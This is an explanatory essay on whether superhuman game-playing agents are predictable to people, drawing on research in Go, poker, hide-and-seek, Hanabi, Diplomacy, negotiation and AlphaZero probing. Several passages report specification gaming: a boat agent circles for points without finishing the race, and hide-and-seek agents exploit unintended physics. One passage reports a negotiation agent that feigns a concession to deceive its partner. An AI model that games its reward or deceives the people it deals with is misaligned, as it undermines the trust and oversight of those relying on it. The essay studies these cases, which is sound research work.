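People would have had trouble learning from the programs' moves if they could not understand them at all. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after moves the program would have made. For example, if the program gives Black a 52% chance after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move is three percentage points worse. They generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns to make these comparisons.

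Researchers found that human Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and that the improvement coincided with more previously unrecorded moves. According to *AI makes humans better*, a press report relayed on a Go forum, 62% of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88% in 2018.

The timing supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes another study, in which the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly stable until a free, open-source engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army had no access to the engine and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less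 likely that a general change in professional Go explains the improvement, although a small group can improve without the change being statistically significant.

Using a program as the judge is somewhat circular, because a player who memorised the moves it rates highest would score well without understanding them. This seems tolerable when the program is much stronger than any human, since agreeing with it usually means playing better. But the scores don't show how well the players understood the moves.

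The Go evidence shows that professionals could learn moves that had once astonished them. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those moves, or could predict the next surprising one. Players have probably become better at guessing what programs of the kind they study will do. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that chess grandmasters have also applied concepts that researchers extracted from an AI system, but it describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

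### Bets a hundred times the size of the pot

Poker players don't see one another's cards, so unpredictability is part of playing well. In 2017, a program called Libratus defeated top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, who developed Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls that people had seen an earlier program lose in 2015 and concluded that computers were far from threatening the best humans. Some told the team they hadn't believed anyone could beat the professionals by such a margin.

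Libratus's opponents were also unprepared for the size of some of its bets. With $100 in the pot, a human would typically bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent holding the second-best possible hand might still spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

The reason such a bet can work is fairly simple. Suppose the pot is *P*, the bet is *B*, there is no further betting, and the bettor has either the best hand or nothing. A player who calls wins *P* + *B* if the bet is a bluff and loses *B* otherwise. If the bettor bluffs a fraction *q* of the times he makes this bet, calling breaks even when

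*q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives *q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*)

The bluffing rate *q* is one third for a $100 bet into a $100 pot and just under one half for a $10,000 bet. At these rates, the opponent gains nothing on average by calling or folding, even if he knows the rate exactly. The huge bet allows more bluffing than a normal one and leaves the opponent almost no information about whether it is a bluff.

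This may explain why the professionals lost even though the team gave them a record, at the end of each day, of every hand Libratus had held, including those a human opponent would never have shown. Knowing how a player bluffs in general doesn't reveal whether he is bluffing now. For the same reason, even someone with a perfect copy of such a program couldn't predict its next bet if the program chose at random. A human who bluffed in the right proportions would be just as hard to predict, so this kind of unpredictability isn't evidence that a program thinks differently from people.

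Strong players already knew about large overbets but had misjudged them. Brown says they ignored these bets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. After the match, overbets became much more popular in high-stakes games.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In Go and poker, the rules define every legal move, so an observer could at least have considered an unexpected one. A simulated physical world offers possibilities that nobody has written down. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in such a world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each team had one to three agents, which could move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

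At each step, every hider received a reward of +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They received nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

The teams went through six phases, each a response to the one before:

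| Games played in training | Team | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together into a shelter and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
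| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. They had overlooked that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore move the box by pushing itself forward. The researchers called this "box surfing".

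The researchers knew the agents' reward exactly, and the seekers did what it encouraged, but the researchers were wrong about which actions were possible. Someone who thought carefully about the movement rule could have worked out that box surfing was possible, but they would have needed a reason to look. In an early version with no boundaries, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In another case, hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp out through the corner of the play area. In OpenAI's account of the experiment, the researchers write that they didn't know their environment supported some of the agents' strategies. This is a more worrying failure than missing a Go move, because a developer who doesn't know what a system can do also doesn't know what to forbid.

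People couldn't have forecast the six phases from the rules alone either. Fewer phases appeared when the researchers varied the layout of the world less during training. With much smaller batches of experience for each update, the agents did not reach the fourth phase before training ended.

Still, most of the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour is easy to recognise, because people also build shelters, climb over walls and hide ladders. Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. Those agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and the researchers judged the hide-and-seek agents far more understandable. The researchers made this judgement by eye and compared competition with only one other reward, but the result is evidence against the idea that competition in particular makes behaviour strange.

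People can recognise what an agent is doing and still misjudge the skill behind it. The hiders' experience of building shelters gave them no advantage on a similar task, though an observer might expect it to, as it would for a child who had learned to build forts. When the researchers trained the agents to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up equally good. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

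### Winning without a famous move

A more recent agent became stronger than people, but there is no record of it using surprising strategies. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play an online game in which two players expand armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory, and both move at the same time, every half second.

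The agent learned entirely from games against itself, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for intermediate achievements such as gaining land. An untrained agent almost never finds a distant general, so the researchers started training with the two generals a few squares apart and gradually increased the distance.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent competed in the game's public ranking for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). It had a winning record against both of the highest-rated humans, with 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu.

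These scores make it possible to predict results, though with less confidence than in chess. A bet on the agent in a single game against Mithraaaa would lose about one time in four, but a bet on it over a long series would almost certainly win. Straka and colleagues measure how strong the agent is but don't report which strategies surprised its opponents, so their results can't settle whether it plays in an alien way. The fact that it learned without human examples and beats people doesn't mean that it must.

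The researchers also looked at the network's attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input it draws on, and found most of them hard to interpret. One seemed to track where the enemy general might be, which human players also have to work out. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the general, this head's attention peaked on the correct three-by-three block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the head affects the agent's moves.

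### Counting surprises

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 anecdotes chosen because they were surprising, so it would probably not have included the Generals.io agent. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers and include the Go, poker and hide-and-seek cases and some from the negotiation game Diplomacy. Sixteen are newly documented accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications. This makes the collection a valuable record of what happened, often with details that the original papers left out.

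The paper also concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may be true, but the 26 cases can't establish it, because they could have come from a hundred experiments or from a million. To estimate how often surprises happen, researchers would also need to count the systems that behaved as expected, and ideally write down their expectations before training. In most of these cases, we know what people expected only from what they said afterwards.

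Success probably also affects which moves people remember. Move 37 is famous partly because AlphaGo won the game. If AlphaGo had lost, commentators might have called the move a blunder.

The collection also doesn't show whether competition causes surprising behavior, because many of its examples involve no learning opponent. In one, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as its reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In another, from 2002, an automated search for a circuit that would produce a steady signal instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Both systems found a gap between what the researchers rewarded and what they wanted, which a learner can do without an opponent.

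Some of the strategies that surprised researchers were already known in game theory, and a game theorist who knew the earlier work might have predicted them. In one experiment, agents trained on a repeated game in which each player is tempted to cheat the other, and each agent took into account how its actions would change what its opponent learned. The agents arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and cheating only in response to cheating. Game theorists had known about this strategy for decades. Agents in a follow-up study found a form of extortion, in which one player secures the larger share of any gains from cooperating. Theorists had described that strategy only about ten years earlier.

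## Experiments with and without human data

An agent that has never seen a human game may play strangely because it lacks that data, because it is stronger than people, or because the game rewards moves that people overlook. Researchers can't easily distinguish these causes by studying records of surprising play. They can distinguish them better by training similar agents with and without human data and pairing them with unfamiliar partners. The results depend heavily on the type of game.

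### Games that need no human examples

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the equilibrium's average result against any opponent. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average, whether the opponent is an expert or always plays rock.

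John von Neumann published the general result in 1928. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average payoff when she uses strategy *x* and her opponent uses *y*, then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

The left side is the highest payoff she can guarantee if her opponent knows her strategy. The right side is the lowest payoff he can hold her to if she knows his. Since the two are equal, neither player loses anything by revealing an equilibrium strategy, such as bluffing at the right rate in poker.

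Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that, with enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. In a balanced game, the resulting strategy won't lose on average to anyone. The agent doesn't need to know how people play, and its moves may look very odd without making its strategy any weaker.

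This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate, because there may then be many equilibria, and a strategy from one can do badly with a partner who is playing another. For example, agents that invent a language from scratch will almost certainly not arrive at English, so they will be poor partners for an English speaker however long they train. In cooperative games like this, unfamiliar habits do lower an agent's score, so its score with new partners roughly measures how well its habits fit theirs.

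### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten unlabelled levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine levers and 0.9 for the other.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1.0 every time. A separately trained agent also settles on one of the nine, but independently, so agents from different training runs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if they both picked the remaining lever, but self-play never leads agents to it because partners who train together can always score slightly higher with one of the nine.

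Hu and colleagues propose a method called other-play, which prepares agents for partners who made their arbitrary choices differently. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂), the average payoff when the players use π₁ and π₂. Other-play instead maximises

the average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that insists on one of them now scores only 0.11 in training, so it learns to pull the odd one. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents coordinated on the odd lever with separately trained agents as well as with their own partners.

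These agents never saw any human behaviour. Someone who understood the game and the training method could still predict which lever they would pull, which nobody could do for a pair trained by self-play. So an agent's choices can be made predictable without human data. But people might well choose differently from these agents. If the levers were numbered, many people would probably pull the first one, while other-play is designed to ignore labels.

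### Hanabi with partners and strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, numbered from 1 to 5, and can score at most 25 points. A player can spend a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The game ends if the players make three wrong plays.

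Hint tokens are limited, so it helps if a hint conveys more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how self-play agents might use the hint "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left". This works if both players know the code.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired each agent with the others trained by the same method. Some agents were also trained to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

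| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play with their training partners. When agents play with partners they did not train with, the best method scores almost nine times as much as plain self-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but under the partner's convention the hint meant to play its second.

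Nothing seems to have steered the plain self-play agents toward a particular way of playing. They couldn't understand one another either, so they didn't share a machine style that only humans found foreign. Their failure with people is therefore weak evidence of an alien kind of reasoning, since two people using a privately agreed code would be just as hard for a stranger to follow.

Other-play doesn't eliminate private codes. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabelled only the colours, so a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" still works after the relabelling. One of their other-play agents used this rule.

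They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. The average score was 9.15 with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. When different people played the same shuffled deck with the two agents, the other-play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

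Unlike some self-play agents, the one in this test did well with other programs, averaging 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. It did much worse with these people than that score suggested. Some of the gap may be due to the players' limited skill, and the experiment did not include pairs of humans for comparison.

Expert human players also rely on conventions that outsiders don't know. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected games from hanab.live, a website whose players have developed a large set of strategies called the H-group conventions. In the 1,858 two-player games they released, people averaged 23.37 points, close to the self-play agents' scores with their own partners. A beginner would presumably find some of these players' hints confusing too, but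 could look up the conventions, while nobody has written a guide to the ones a self-play agent uses.

Dizdarević and colleagues used more than 100,000 two-player games to train agents that imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to make them stronger while keeping them close to human play. These agents stand in for people in tests of other systems. The researchers tested methods with and without human data, along with the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods still have significant difficulty working with human-like partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) also describes playing with unfamiliar partners as the hard part of Hanabi.

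### How much a hint conveys

A low score shows that players failed to coordinate, but not how much they relied on unspoken meanings. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures that reliance directly. For each card played, the researchers calculate its chance of failing from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

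Suppose the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and playing it would fail in five of them. A player who takes the hints literally should expect to fail 62.5% of the time. If such plays fail only 30% of the time, the gap is 32.5 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player has no outside information and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap therefore means that the partner's choices carried extra information.

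The gap was 26.2 points in games between people, 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners, and −0.6 for pairs of AI agents. These agents followed hand-written rules and mostly played cards that were certain to be safe, so their result doesn't rule out conventions among AI agents in general. A pair of self-play agents with a private code would probably have a large gap, because the gap measures whether hints carry extra meaning, not whether an outsider could understand it.

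The games between people and AI partners are more informative. Two of the three AI partners chose hints based on what they intended the person to do next. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. Judged by the literal meaning of the hints alone, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing across partners, at 38 to 41%. But people failed on 14.4% of plays with one of the intention-based partners, compared with 34.4% with Outer. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people across partners. People seem able to infer an AI partner's intentions when those intentions determine its hints.

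Fukushima and colleagues also examined five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that uses no human games. A level-one agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content. A level-two agent interprets them as if a level-one agent had chosen them, and so on. The gap grew steadily from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest. The highest-level agents played cards that looked three times as risky on a literal reading but failed less often.

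This suggests another way to get conventions that outsiders can work out. Each level builds on the one below, starting from the literal meaning of the hints, so someone who knew the procedure could in principle reconstruct what a hint meant. By contrast, nobody could work out a convention like "blue means play the leftmost card" from the rules of Hanabi.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Only one player can win, but almost everyone needs temporary allies to do so. All players reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

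Most earlier agents learned from human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, for example, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a dataset of more than 150,000 games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. They first tested the method on a two-player version, in which France fights Austria under the same rules. Over 26 games against top players, DORA's average score was 78%, statistically adjusted to reduce the effect of luck.

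Self-play was enough in this zero-sum game, as the theory suggests. But the theory's guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, and DORA had learned an approximation. When the researchers trained another program specifically to beat DORA, the new program won about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, equally good players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One copy of DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11%. One SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so the 11% doesn't show that DORA was simply the weaker player. Each agent did much better in a group that shared its way of playing.

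A lone DORA also did badly among copies of a second DORA that had started training from different random settings. It scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which of the two was outnumbered. Bakhtin and colleagues think separate runs may have reached different equilibria. In Diplomacy, one player's order to support an attack has to match the other player's attack exactly. A group can settle on any of several ways to coordinate an attack, and a newcomer who expects a different one will get little help.

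The researchers trained another agent with the same basic method, but started it from networks that had learned from human games. During training, it still drew its candidate moves from the human-trained network. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, far above the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player, and 3.2% against six DORAs. Reinforcement learning had made it much stronger among agents with human-like habits, but no better suited to playing among DORAs.

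### Staying close to human play

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues changed what the agent tries to achieve. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives a probability τ(*a*) that a person would choose action *a*. The agent then chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

expected payoff − λ × *D*(π, τ)

where *D*(π, τ) is the sum over all actions of π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]. This divergence is zero if the agent plays exactly like the imitation network, and it grows as the agent favours actions people rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

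τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. An agent that only maximized its payoff would always choose B. At λ = 1, the agent chooses B 23% of the time, because 0.1 × *e* is about 0.27, and 0.27/(0.9 + 0.27) is 0.23. At λ = 0.1, it chooses B 99.96% of the time. So an agent with a small λ departs from human habits when another action is worth clearly more, but follows them when two actions are worth about the same.

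The rule could also suppress strong moves that people rarely play. If humans chose B only 1 time in 10,000, the rate given for AlphaGo's shoulder hit, and B were still worth 1, the agent would choose it 69% of the time at λ = 0.1 but only about 0.03% of the time at λ = 1. Developers who want an agent to stay close to human play may have to give up some of the moves that make it better than people.

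Keeping the imitation network fixed also matters, because if it changed with the agent, many small departures from human play could add up to a large one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a similar method and always measures divergence from the same imitation of human play, to keep the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this approach to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During training, the method assumes that players differ in how closely they follow human habits. When choosing its own moves after the first turn, Diplodocus uses a λ of just 0.0001, so the penalty has little effect. Diplodocus therefore seems to be compatible with people mainly because it learned what works among players who behave somewhat like humans.

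Both versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the points, and ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. A newly trained DORA, which used no human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd out of 43. The training procedures were otherwise largely the same, so the comparison is good evidence that human data helped.

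It is weaker evidence that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The standard error on its average scores was four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't settle the question. The results also don't clearly distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot, which learned to do well against a straightforward imitation of human play and averaged 23%.

The researchers also checked how often each agent's preferred move matched the human's in about 630 games that the imitation network hadn't trained on. Agents without the penalty matched human moves less often as training continued, including one that had started from human games. The more strongly anchored version of Diplodocus improved its score while still matching human moves well. So starting from human examples wasn't enough to keep an agent's play human-like through long reinforcement learning.

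Matching human moves differs somewhat from being predictable to humans. Three expert players gave some evidence on predictability when they reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't account for vindictiveness. The same expert found the less strongly anchored Diplodocus "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances", and thought opponents might exploit this. Another said that this version made some moves that you wouldn't expect from a person but that were stronger than a person's, and the third thought it played very badly. The two comments on this version's predictability are compatible, since an observer can understand an agent's goals without foreseeing its moves.

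### Negotiators that drifted from English

When agents communicate in words, reinforcement learning can cause semantic drift, a gradual change in what the words mean or how they are used. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, where they trained agents to divide a collection of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If two agents failed to reach a deal, both got nothing.

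The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve their scores. When the researchers updated both agents, the agents' messages diverged from human language. This makes sense because the reward depended on the deal, not the wording. As long as both agents changed together, a message could help them reach a deal without meaning what it would mean to a person.

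To limit divergence from human language, Lewis and colleagues trained only one agent at a time, against a partner that stayed fixed at the imitation stage. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. A little divergence remained. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that this might reflect different negotiating decisions rather than worse English. A similar concern now arises about language models whose written reasoning changes during reinforcement learning.

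The fixed partner kept the language readable but was a poor model of human behaviour. The strongest agent simulated possible continuations of the conversation before each message. Against the imitation agent, it averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94% of the time. With people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the plain imitation agent. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and people often preferred getting nothing to giving in. Like DORA, it had trained with partners that didn't retaliate for earlier treatment.

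Human data kept the agent's language and tactics familiar enough to understand, but it didn't make the agent's statements trustworthy. In one negotiation, the agent valued only the two hats, but it began by asking for everything except the ball. It then pretended to make a concession by giving up the books, which were worthless to it, and got the hats for a full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and Lewis and colleagues found many similar cases, but a person who haggles would recognise it immediately.

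### Altered images and familiar features

Adversarial training can also make a network more human-like, at least when "adversarial" refers to inputs altered to cause errors. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained on images altered in the most damaging way the researchers could find. In symbols, this training looks for network settings θ that minimise the average of

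max over δ in Δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)

where *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *L* measures the network's error, and Δ is the set of permitted alterations. This is formally a zero-sum contest, since the alteration δ tries to increase the same error that training tries to reduce.

The researchers then took one image and adjusted it until the network's representation of it resembled that of a very different image. With an ordinary classifier, the adjusted image usually looked almost the same as before, but with an adversarially trained one, it came to look like the second image. The adversarially trained classifier gave the same result for types of object that hadn't appeared in its training.

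They found a similar difference when they adjusted images to activate a single feature of the network as strongly as possible. With ordinary networks, this often produced patterns that looked meaningless, while with adversarially trained ones it produced shapes that people could recognise. The adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on the features that people use, though earlier work had found that such training slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

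According to Engstrom and colleagues, the networks became more human-like because the permitted changes were small ones that don't affect what people see, and not simply because the networks faced an adversary. A network that must ignore those changes has to ignore some of the same things that people ignore. The researchers' choice of permitted changes, Δ, therefore supplied information about human vision, even though the training used no human examples beyond the labelled photographs. An opponent in self-play has no such restriction and can make any move the rules allow.

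## Looking inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, so any human chess idea in its network must come from the game and not from human players. That makes it a good test of whether the rules of chess make some concepts, such as an exposed king, useful to any player, a possibility raised by Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. But researchers need a way to tell which concepts a network's activity represents.

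### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted probes to every layer of AlphaZero's network at many stages of its training.

They first wrote each concept as a function that gives a number for any chess position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 or 0, while mobility is a score for how freely the pieces can move. They then fed the network up to 100,000 positions and recorded its activity at one layer. Next, they looked for weights that turn this activity into the value of the concept:

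estimate = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

The *z*s are the numbers the layer produces, and the probe learns the *w*s and *b*. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the sum into a probability. A penalty on the size of the weights makes the probe use only some of the numbers. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The researchers tested the probe on 30,000 new positions and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

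The probe has to be simple because the board already determines whether a king is exposed, and a powerful probe could work this out even if the network hadn't. A probe that only takes a weighted sum can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already worked out the answer. To check this, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, and these usually scored low.

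### Human concepts without human games

Some of the concepts came from the formula that Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, uses to evaluate positions. The formula includes human ideas such as king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Their probes could at least partly recover many of these concepts from AlphaZero's network. In many cases, the probes' scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, the scores typically rose until about the tenth of 20 layers and then levelled off.

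AlphaZero's evaluations also came to resemble what human players teach. McGrath and colleagues used a formula to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the conventional values, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. When they used broader concepts instead, material and space mattered early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, described a similar order based on games between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training, before he saw the other results.

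AlphaZero developed something like the human concept of king safety without human examples. This supports the idea that the rules of chess favour certain concepts, though it doesn't show that AlphaZero learned them the way people did.

AlphaZero's range of opening moves narrowed during training, while the range played by humans widened over time. The untrained network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. By the end of training, its range was equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. In games recorded before 1800, humans nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, but by the end of the twentieth century top players' range was equivalent to about four moves. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human record mostly covers fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its play as a beginner.

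Separate training runs didn't always produce the same play either. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, many players today consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of AlphaZero's four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favoured the other reply. Someone who knew the rules, the reward and the training procedure still couldn't have predicted which reply a particular run would favour. Agents in the lever game also make arbitrary choices, but in chess such a choice doesn't put the player at a disadvantage, because the opponent doesn't have to match it.

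### Readable concepts and used concepts

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. Similarly, a speedometer's needle shows a car's speed, but holding the needle still won't slow the car.

For example, McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network for concepts used by the chess engine Stockfish. One of these, imbalance, scores the mix of pieces each side has. They could read imbalance from the network's early layers but not from the last layer before its outputs. It also received almost no weight when they used Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's evaluations. The network seems to compute something related to imbalance as an intermediate step without using it directly to judge the position.

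That evidence is only correlational. To find out whether part of a network affects its moves, researchers have to change that part and see what happens. In ablation, they set some of the network's activity to zero. In activation patching, they replace it with activity from a different position. In steering, they push it in a direction associated with a concept. If strengthening a pattern that a probe has found doesn't change the network's moves, the pattern may reflect the concept without influencing which moves the network chooses.

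### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that somebody had already thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues worked from AlphaZero's choices instead, looking for knowledge that the program has and people don't. They cite AlphaGo's shoulder hit as an example of such knowledge. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

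Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with others that it rated lower. They assumed that some concept favours the chosen plan, and that a list of numbers, *v*, represents this concept at a given layer. They looked for a *v* with few and small entries for which

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) > *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

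where *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activity *t* moves into the chosen plan, and *z*⁻(*t*) is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it works like a meter for the concept. The inequality requires the meter to read higher throughout the chosen plan. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is the other way round.

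The researchers looked for advanced concepts using positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They searched two late layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than human games did. In one of them, activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for grandmaster games.

This method produces many vectors that represent familiar concepts or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the trained version less than 20% of the time in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved faster than students taught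 with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left fewer than 2% of the original ones.

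These filters limit what the study can show about how unfamiliar AlphaZero's thinking is. The first filter would have discarded any concept too difficult for a weaker version of AlphaZero to learn from examples, along with the meaningless vectors, so the strangest concepts in the network may be among those that nobody examined. The novelty filter shows that a concept is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may know an idea well and rarely use it.

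One of the surviving concepts involved a puzzle in which a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour provoked Black into advancing a pawn, which weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up a queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still have the better position. White would have been losing if Black had not advanced the pawn.

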